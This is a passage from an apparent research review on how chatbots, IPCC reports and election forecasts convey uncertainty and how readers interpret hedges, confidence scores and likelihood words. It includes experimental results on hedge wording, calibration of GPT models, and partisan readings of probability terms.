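First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is weak evidence that the wording matters. People without the AI were the most accurate, partly because the AI was wrong so often and partly because nearly all searched the web.

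An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| | Final answer correct when the AI was right | Final answer correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
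| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People who saw only answers without hedges followed the AI on about 67% of the questions it got wrong. The rate was roughly 52% among people who saw some answers hedged in the first person, and 60% among those who saw some hedged impersonally. Both of these rates are averages over hedged and unhedged answers.

The table also suggests the two wordings worked differently. An impersonal hedge made people much more cautious about the answer it was attached to, but not about the others. In the first-person group, people were also more cautious about answers that had no hedge. They may have read "I'm not sure" as a comment on the whole system and "It's not clear" as a comment on one question. Their explanations fit this reading, since 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limits for its uncertainty, compared with 7.4% of the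 impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid such hedges.

Random hedges could help in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so adding one at random raises accuracy only if the AI is right on less than about 74% of questions (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For an impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. If a chatbot is right more often than that, its hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers to raise accuracy.

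### Hedges in the right and the wrong places

A warning can fail because users ignore a good signal or follow a bad one. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared good and bad signals in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used recorded games in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model, out of the person's sight, picked one of 24 similar-looking pieces. The study's 210 participants read these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

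| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

In the original messages, the AI often just repeated the person's own vague words, and people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped considerably, even without mentioning uncertainty, because people could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. A chatbot could likewise give the number, date and amount of the ballot measure it is describing, so that a voter can notice if it has the wrong one.

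Poelitz and colleagues knew which moves were wrong, so they could add hedges to about half of the errors and to no correct moves. Participants accepted 34% of those errors with the hedges, down from 59% with the description alone, and their acceptance of correct moves hardly changed. With hedges placed this well, participants judged the moves about as accurately as people who could see the board. But some still ignored the hedges, even though every hedged move was wrong.

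Because no real product knows in advance which of its answers are wrong, the more realistic version added a hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold. Of the 42 moves this rule picked out, 29 (69%) were wrong. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, since about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong. When moves were hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for right moves and from 57% to 41% for wrong ones. The drop for wrong moves was not significant, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test the drop for right moves separately.

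If accepting a right move and declining a wrong one both count as good decisions, hedges on errors raised the share of good decisions by about 11 percentage points compared with the description alone, and the model's own hedges lowered it by about 2. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted moves at the same rates, the model's own hedges would have lowered it by about 16 points. The actual loss may be smaller, since declining a move could mean only asking the AI to explain it. Participants were also judging someone else's game, which their choices did not affect.

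### Where a model's confidence comes from

Chatbot makers have three common ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. The one that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigns to each word or part of a word it writes. These probabilities depend partly on how the model words its answer, and some companies don't release them. Poelitz and colleagues could get them for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

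Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary. Better versions first group the answers by meaning, so that "$60 a year" and "$5 a month" count as the same estimate. If seven of ten answers put the cost of the invented housing measure at $60 a year, the display could show 70%. This method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

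Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to divide its confidence among all the available pieces, then compared the result with its word probabilities on 554 moves. The model was right on 53% of the moves.

| Source of confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a right move above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
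| Word probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Word probabilities, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated percentages | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

To calculate the calibration error, one sorts the moves into groups by confidence, measures the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct moves, and averages the gaps. The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct move had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random confidence scores would give 0.50.

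Word probabilities made the model look almost certain, although it was right only about half the time. Rescaling them against known answers removed most of this overconfidence but did not make them better at separating right moves from wrong ones. A display of the rescaled scores would show nearly the same percentage for every answer. On the harder moves in the study with participants, the ranking figure for stated percentages was 0.50, which explains why the model's own hedges performed so badly.

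Newer models were not clearly better at distinguishing their right moves from their wrong ones. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a measure of the spread in each model's stated confidence separated the two with scores between 0.55 and 0.66. Hedging the more uncertain half of the moves would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. If a chatbot hedged at the same rates and were right on 90% of political questions, only about 12% to 16% of its hedges would be on wrong answers, and users would have good reason to start ignoring the hedges.

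The models' uncertainty did rise with some kinds of difficulty. As the instructions went from very specific to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' uncertainty rose with them. When Poelitz and colleagues instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty barely changed. The model was usually as confident as before, but in a lookalike. A voter could have the same problem if the ballot had two housing bonds with similar names. The chatbot might describe the wrong bond with no sign of doubt, even though it would express doubt about a vaguely worded question.

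The models also tended to guess when they could have asked. With pictures of the pieces, GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 6.2% of turns, although about a third of its moves were wrong. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Only GPT-5's questions were clearly concentrated where they would have helped. These results come from one kind of puzzle, and a model's calibration on facts about legislation could be better or worse.

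### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. The researchers gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. A control group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups each saw one display: a bar with one score for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each argument for or against the answer, or text in which less probable words had a darker red background.

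Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time versus 67% in the control group. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that long stretches of unmarked text looked reassuring, especially since the model was often confident when wrong. Some participants said the marks helped them decide what to check, while others disliked the marks.

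The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, it did not help them judge well, because none of the displays improved accuracy. The whole-answer score also made people less confident in their own answers, but it had no significant effect on agreement or checking.

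These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each display used a different layout and a different method of estimating uncertainty. But they show that displaying uncertainty can lead people to check less, which is the opposite of its purpose.

Coloured text worked much better in an earlier experiment. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to use a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some people saw measurements in red when the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the one comparison that the tool usually got wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

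The improvement came mainly from follow-up questions. Among people who saw coloured text and whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easier task before it. With plain text, only 2 of 19 asked a follow-up on either task.

Two features of Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment made the colours more likely to help. First, they gave the tool the true measurements for everything except the first query of the hard task, so low confidence largely coincided with errors, and a second query returned the right number. Second, they coloured only the numbers, which were what people needed to check. Villavicencio and colleagues coloured words throughout the answer, using scores from a model that was often confidently wrong. A maker who wants to copy the successful version should mark only the figures and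 names that matter, and give users an easy way to check them.

Even then, more than 40% of the people who saw coloured numbers made the wrong choice on the hard task. Some of them had received a wrong number and did not ask again.

### What people take a confidence score to mean

Users can also misread an accurate confidence score. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users in 2025, who interpreted a chatbot's "confidence" in several ways. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

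The same team then showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot reply each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some replies were wrong. Most carried an indicator, such as the words "high confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%) or icons for sources. The experimenters attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong replies.

People rated the accuracy of chatbot replies on a five-point scale. Replies marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct replies also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the arbitrary confidence label affected people's ratings as much as whether the reply was correct. Both effects were small, and even replies marked as low confidence scored well above the middle of the scale.

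Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But trust fell further when a reply marked as high confidence turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. The puzzle study gives a reason to doubt this, since needless hedges turned people away from correct moves. A company that wants to protect its reputation may therefore hedge more than is good for its users. Warren and colleagues' experiment measured impressions, not decisions, so it can't show how much hedging is best.

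People seldom ask for this information. In the same team's survey of 1,000 American AI users, asking for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was the most common. Showing doubt or disagreement automatically would reach people who would never ask for it, but many of them may not know what to do with it.

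### Confident wording in different languages

Confident phrases can mislead as much as missing hedges. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to answer multiple-choice questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a strong expression, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, with French, German and Japanese in between. Two smaller models from Meta were wrong much more often. According to Rathi and colleagues, likely causes include the text that models learn from and training on human ratings that favour answers that sound certain.

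The researchers then showed bilingual people difficult geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" even more often. Chatbots rarely express confidence or doubt unless prompted, so users normally see the plain replies that people question least.

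Counting a chatbot's hedges isn't enough to predict how much people will rely on its replies. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as people do. But bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English, probably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they are a weak sign of real doubt. Participants also relied more on expressions of certainty in Japanese.

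| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded replies people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Product of the two | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row estimates how often someone would follow a strongly worded answer that was wrong. The estimate is rough because the error rates and the reliance rates come from different questions. It also assumes that people can't tell which confident answers are wrong, which is plausible on questions this hard. The models are from 2024, so the error rates are likely out of date, but the differences between readers are a more lasting problem. A company that tested its hedges only on English speakers would not know how well they work in Japanese.

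### Following an assistant with a bad record

People can disregard even the clearest sign of unreliability, a record of wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 American students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. The students learned the correct answer after every conversation, so they could see the assistant's record.

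In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 61% of the students who had seen it fail four times, compared with 95% of those who had seen it succeed four times. The students who had seen it fail later rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

This is less irrational than it looks. The students were least sure of their answer to the last question, with an average confidence of only 21%, and about 40% would have switched by chance alone. The assistant was also right for half of the students on that question, so following it was not always a mistake. They gave their low ratings after the last conversation, and some may have changed their minds about the assistant once they saw the answer. On the fourth question, where they felt surer, the unreliable assistant persuaded only 35% of those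 it disagreed with. The students seem to have learned from its record but still relied on it when they had little other information. Voters asking about an obscure proposition often have little other information too.

People did not learn to be wary in versions of the experiment where Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. No version tested a hedge or a confidence score. But a live conversation persuaded people far more than a bare statement of the AI's answer, which suggests that a small label beside a chat may have to counteract several minutes of fluent argument.

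In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots that users had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers collect. In about 369,000 of these, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

Answers that expressed uncertainty were slightly more likely to lead to a request for evidence than to an objection. Because the hedges were not randomly assigned, this difference may reflect the kinds of questions that produce hedged answers. Biswas and Lin could not see whether people clicked links or searched elsewhere, so the true rate of checking is probably higher than 28.7%.

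The answers often gave users little to check. Almost a third (31.9%) appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some interfaces show sources in other ways that the records may not have kept, so the real gap could be smaller. Users who take a hedge seriously have more work to do when it comes without a source.

### How little of this concerns politics

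None of these experiments used political questions. Participants judged medical facts, puzzle pieces, cars, capital cities and house plants. Rathi and colleagues used a Japanese version of a standard test. That version leaves out the sections on American government, history and foreign policy, and they used the same reduced set in every language. Warren and colleagues' survey did ask about voting information. Between 59% and 72% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident on that subject, fewer than for health, law or finance.

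Hedges could work worse on political questions because voters often have a stake in the answer. A voter might take "I'm not sure" as a reason to dismiss an unwelcome fact but overlook it when the fact is welcome. The warnings about ChatGPT's bias made people resist the economists' consensus regardless of which party it favored, so a hedge might instead make correct answers less persuasive to everyone. An experiment could test which happens by adding hedges to right and wrong answers about a disputed policy and comparing how its supporters and opponents respond.

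Voters also rarely get the feedback that taught the students in Jones and colleagues' study to be cautious. Someone who relies on a wrong estimate of what a housing measure will cost may not find out it was wrong for years, if ever, and by then many other things will have affected the tax bill. Voters therefore can't learn from experience how much to trust a chatbot's stated confidence of 70%.

Until makers measure and publish that, a specific reason for doubt is probably safer than a general hedge. A voter who reads "The county has not published a cost estimate, so this figure assumes a 4% interest rate" can see what is uncertain and what to look up. Such a reason resembles the precise descriptions in the puzzle study, which helped people reject wrong moves without discouraging them from accepting right ones. It also doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy, although the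 reason itself could still be wrong.

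## The IPCC's likelihood words and how partisans read them

Unlike a chatbot's "probably", the IPCC's likelihood words have agreed numbers, and psychologists have studied what readers make of them.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current system in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. One of its two scales is for likelihood, the probability of an event or outcome:

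| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". Two AI models could both call a tax rise "likely" when one puts the chance at 67% and the other at 95%, and a display that compared only their words would show agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors with enough information give a narrower numerical range, such as 90–95%.

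The other scale is for confidence, meaning how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the ratings into a level, and a level such as "high confidence" doesn't stand for a probability such as 80%.

IPCC authors who know too little to give a probability should describe the evidence and agreement instead of using "about as likely as not." Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact, without a qualifier.

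### The seventh assessment

The IPCC appears to be keeping the 2010 scales for its seventh assessment, which should end with a synthesis report in late 2029. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for a February workshop, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. IPCC (2025) lists 12 topics that experts raised for discussion across the whole assessment, including finance and tipping points, but not uncertainty language.

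The IPCC could still change its likelihood language. In March 2026, governments postponed a review of the panel's general procedures to future sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The physical science report is still being drafted, and IPCC (2026) scheduled the report's first expert review for August to October.

Critics have asked for clearer rules. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, mentions complaints that authors applied the system inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. But Miersch, Lamb, Mastrandrea and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose ways to apply the existing guidance to research on policies.

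### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to assign probabilities to the likelihood terms in sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they could look the ranges up. They tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable.

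Some of this pull is probably arithmetic. If the intended value is 95%, a reader can overshoot by at most 5 points but can undershoot by 95. Suppose half of readers take "very likely" to mean 95% and the rest give answers spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The average is then 85%, even though half of the readers were exactly right. The averages therefore exaggerate a typical reader's error, but this arithmetic doesn't explain why different kinds of people give different numbers.

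In *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (2012), Budescu, Por and Broomell repeated the test with more than 500 American adults. People again read the likelihood words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their readings varied with their political ideology and beliefs about climate change. Two people can therefore accept the same IPCC sentence but disagree about how strong its claim is, and a survey that recorded only whether they accepted it would not detect that disagreement.

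Budescu and colleagues also tested a version that printed the numbers in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers' estimates moved closer to the IPCC's ranges and varied less from person to person, and readers distinguished more clearly between the terms. The numbers helped people regardless of their ideology or views on the environment. Differences between ideological groups could still remain, because groups that move towards the right answer by similar amounts stay about as far apart as before.

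*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, used 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. The pull towards 50% and the benefit of printed numbers appeared consistently across the samples, which makes a strong case for printing numbers. The evidence on ideology is narrower because it comes mainly from the United States, where climate change divides the parties unusually sharply. Left and right may not read "likely" differently in every country.

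Readers in the 2009 study misread the terms even when they could consult the official ranges, so explaining a chatbot's vocabulary only on a help page would probably do little to help users understand it.

### When "unlikely" sounds like disagreement

Numbers don't capture everything a likelihood word conveys. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" with positive phrases of about the same strength in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British adults saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility":

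| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people gave | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to an outcome no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

People gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability, but it made them think of reasons the event might not happen and of disagreement among scientists. This may be because people often say "that's unlikely" in everyday speech to contradict someone.

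If a synthesiser model in a multi-model display writes that a large tax rise is "unlikely", some readers may infer that the models disagreed, even if all of them gave the same low probability. Numbers avoid this problem. In another of the experiments, 802 people judged warming projections attributed to the IPCC and perceived more scientific agreement behind "10–33% probability" than behind "unlikely".

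Describing an outcome as likely, rather than its opposite as unlikely, can also help. Participants saw more consensus behind a statement that warming was likely to stay below 2°C than behind one that it was unlikely to exceed 2°C. But they saw no more consensus when "likely" was followed by "not" than when the statement used "unlikely", so the sentence has to describe what will probably happen.

The effect of "unlikely" persisted after Juanchich and colleagues accounted for people's political orientation and belief in climate change, although it weakened when a projection went beyond what participants expected. So not every misreading of a likelihood word is partisan. Positive phrasing also has a drawback in politics, because it draws attention to the event happening. A campaign that wanted voters to worry about a remote risk would prefer "there is a chance of fraud" to "fraud is unlikely".

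### Ranges that suit both sides

A numerical range also leaves room for interpretation, because "2 to 6 degrees" doesn't show whether the middle is more probable than the ends. In three studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues found that people filled in this missing information partly according to their motivations and worldviews. The bias remained after accounting for how good people were with numbers, but it shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

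For the invented housing measure, a display might give the typical homeowner's cost as "$60 to $140 a year". A supporter can treat $60 as the realistic figure and an opponent can treat $140 that way, and both can cite the AI. Adding "most likely about $90, with both ends improbable" would make both readings harder to defend, if someone had done the analysis to support it.

If one model estimates a cost of $60 and another $140, the range between them shows only how far apart the two estimates are. The true cost could easily be $200. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to explain what determines the outer bounds of a range and to report the chance of values outside it. A display that can't provide this information should show the two figures separately, each with its assumption about interest rates.

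### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials and journalists sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty stated either in words or as a numerical range.

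People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges did little to reduce trust. The fear that disclosing uncertainty undermines trust therefore seems exaggerated, at least when a communicator says how large the uncertainty is.

These ratings don't measure whether people rely on a source, and hedges did change how often people followed an answer in the chatbot experiments. The two sets of results are compatible, since someone can think a source is honest and still decide not to act on a figure described as doubtful. The facts also came from official statistics and established research, and readers may be less forgiving of a range from a chatbot, especially if they think its maker favours the other party.

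### Election forecasts and the meaning of 84%

Election forecasts have already put probabilities in front of millions of voters, and a precise number turned out to be easy to misread. A forecast can give a candidate's expected share of the vote or the chance of winning, and the second number is usually much further from 50%. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, the chance of winning a two-candidate race is

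chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) / typical error)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point, and the typical error is its standard deviation in percentage points.

| Expected share of the vote | Chance of winning, typical error of 2 points | Chance of winning, typical error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 84% | 69% |
| 54% | 98% | 84% |

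A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote can have an 84% chance of winning, which means losing about one time in six. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share, or for near certainty, will think the outcome is settled.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found in *Projecting Confidence* that win probabilities made participants more certain of the result than forecasts of vote share did, and that some people confused the two. In a separate game, participants could pay to vote for their side and earned money if it won. A higher stated chance of victory made them less likely to vote. In survey data from 2016, Americans who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report voting. This was only a correlation, and people who don't plan to vote may simply follow politics less closely.

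This game is very different from a real election because its players had little reason to vote except money, while real voters also act from habit, duty or a wish to express support. The experiments are good evidence that people misread win probabilities, but much weaker evidence that forecasts changed the result in 2016, a possibility that Westwood and colleagues raise only as a question.

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), two of whom had built *The Economist*'s forecast, wrote probably the fullest reply from the forecasters' side, *Information, Incentives, and Goals in Election Forecasts*. They recommend ways to communicate uncertainty better, but also point out that it is hard to tell whether a forecaster has stated the right amount of it, because presidential elections are rare. Forecasters also have reputations to protect, which can influence how cautious a number they publish.

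By conventional statistical standards, it would take roughly 50 independent races, or 200 years of presidential elections, to distinguish a forecaster whose 85% favourites win 85% of the time from one whose 85% favourites win only 70% of the time. Chatbot makers can check far more answers, so they have less excuse for publishing an untested percentage.

Later research has examined how the form of a forecast affects people. Urminsky and Shen (2019), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, found that people formed more extreme beliefs from a stated chance of winning than from an equivalent forecast of the margin. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023) showed 1,327 people in 15 states forecasts of the 2022 elections for governor during the campaign, using one of four designs. One design showed the range of possible results for each candidate. The other three used dots for equally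 probable outcomes, and in one of these the dots fell through a board of pegs.

The graphics heightened emotions, increased trust in the forecasts and slightly affected people's intention to take part in the election. The small effect on intentions is somewhat reassuring about turnout, though people don't always act on their intentions. Two of the designs also created differences in emotion and trust between partisans, especially when the forecast favoured a Republican.

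A chatbot asked about a close race would do better to give the expected vote and its range before the chance of winning. If it also gives the chance of winning, it could add how often a favourite with that chance loses.

### Whether models and people use the words alike

When a chatbot says "likely", readers need to know whether it uses the word as they do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people.

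The models ranked the words in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They placed most other words somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean a chance near zero with others who take it to mean a chance near 50%.

Pairs of opposites show the upward shift more clearly. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. People's add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%, so the models assign the two words probabilities about 5 points higher on average. This difference is small compared with the variation among human readers. Petridis and colleagues also looked for a greater shift in negative words such as "unlikely", but found only suggestive evidence of one.

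When the models were prompted to explain their numbers, each model's answers became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. A multi-model display could therefore show two models using the same word for noticeably different probabilities.

The models were shown each word on its own, but context can change how they read it. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models gave the same expression a higher probability when it went with a statement they took to be true than with one they took to be false. People do this too, but much less. People's beliefs about climate similarly affect how they read the IPCC. A synthesiser model that reads "the measure will probably raise rents" in another model's answer may report the claim as stronger or weaker depending on what it already takes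 to be true about rents.

The number a model gives for "likely" may differ from how often its "likely" answers are right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 uncertainty phrases, had models use such phrases in their answers, and checked whether answers with more confident phrases were more often correct. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the phrases predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance.

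Duan and colleagues then ignored the human ratings and learned a number for each phrase from how often a model's answers containing that phrase were right. These numbers predicted errors better than other methods that need only one answer from the model. A display could print the numbers beside the words, but it would need a separate list for each model. It would also have to convert every model's words into numbers before it could show whether two models agreed.

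The opposite approach is to change the words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust the estimate using the model's past accuracy, and look up phrases that convey the adjusted level. Another model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. Because readers interpret the same phrase differently, the method treats each phrase as a spread of interpretations. Across five open-weight models, the rewriting reduced calibration errors by up to 58%.

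The "readers" who judged how confident each phrase sounded were AI models. People and models interpret "possible" so differently that a phrase that suits the models may mislead a person. A single spread also treats differences between readers as noise. Budescu and colleagues' American results suggest that conservatives and liberals sometimes read "likely" differently. When they do, no phrase will be calibrated for both groups, though a printed number comes closer.

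### What an AI display could borrow

The most useful thing to borrow is probably the separation of likelihood from confidence. Suppose three models all expect the housing measure to cost homeowners more than $50 a year, and all rely on the same county estimate. The display could say:

"Likely (66–100%) to cost a typical homeowner more than $50 a year. Evidence: limited, one county estimate. Agreement: high, three of three models."

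Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when it comes from several consistent and independent lines of high-quality work, so the evidence here stays limited no matter how many models agree. The IPCC's agreement rating also refers to the research it assesses, so a display of agreement among models should be clearly labeled as a count of models.

The note also gives good advice on procedure. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins. Multi-model displays already do something similar when the models answer separately, but they lose part of the benefit if the synthesiser hides the spread of their answers. The note also suggests giving both sides of a probability, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A voter could read that a measure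 has a 70% chance of costing less than $100 a year and a 30% chance of costing more, so both campaigns would have a figure to quote.

An AI display can copy the IPCC's vocabulary far more easily than the work behind it. The sixth assessment involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, according to SWP, a German research institute. Authors must give a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing the evidence and agreement behind it. They respond to every outside comment on their drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. Governments then approve the summary line by line. A reader who doubts a "very likely" can find out who made the judgment and why, although this process doesn't guarantee that the judgment is right.

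A chatbot's "likely" normally has no such record behind it. The organisers of the February workshop wrote in the background paper, which the IPCC has not endorsed, that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings at all. They cited research showing that general-purpose models tend to be overconfident. That is a reason to test and correct a model's ratings, but it doesn't show that a model could never produce good ones. The stronger objection is that someone must be answerable for weighing the evidence.

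Borrowing the IPCC's terms could do harm if a maker hasn't tested its chatbot's words against known answers, because readers who recognise the terms may assume a process similar to the IPCC's. After testing, the maker could replace the official range with how often the chatbot's "likely" answers had been right. The voter would still need the line about the county estimate to know what to check.

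## A carbon-tax question: what uncertainty means for values

A voter might ask a chatbot "Should my country adopt a carbon tax?", meaning a tax that charges companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide their fuel releases, and get the reply "Probably yes (70% confident)". Only part of that question has an outcome that the 70% could be checked against, even though the figure looks like a percentage in a weather forecast.

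| Part of the question | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | How much would emissions, petrol prices and factory jobs change? | Measurements, plus an estimate of what would have happened without the tax |
| The user's priorities | Does this voter care more about lower fuel bills or lower emissions? | The voter's own judgment |
| Contested principles | How much does a country owe to people born in 2100? | No agreed test |

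The parts overlap a little. For example, a display that shows factory jobs instead of total employment reflects a view about which jobs matter.

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about a carbon tax because they hold different principles. Suppose the tax would prevent $1,000 of damage 75 years from now. Economists usually shrink future benefits by a yearly discount rate. At 1% a year, the $1,000 counts as about $474 today, and at 4% it counts as about $53. Part of the rate may be a forecast that future people will be richer. Another part may give people less weight simply because they will live later, and no measurement can show whether that is fair. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* points out that this kind of uncertainty would remain even with complete information about the world.

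### Scoring the effects

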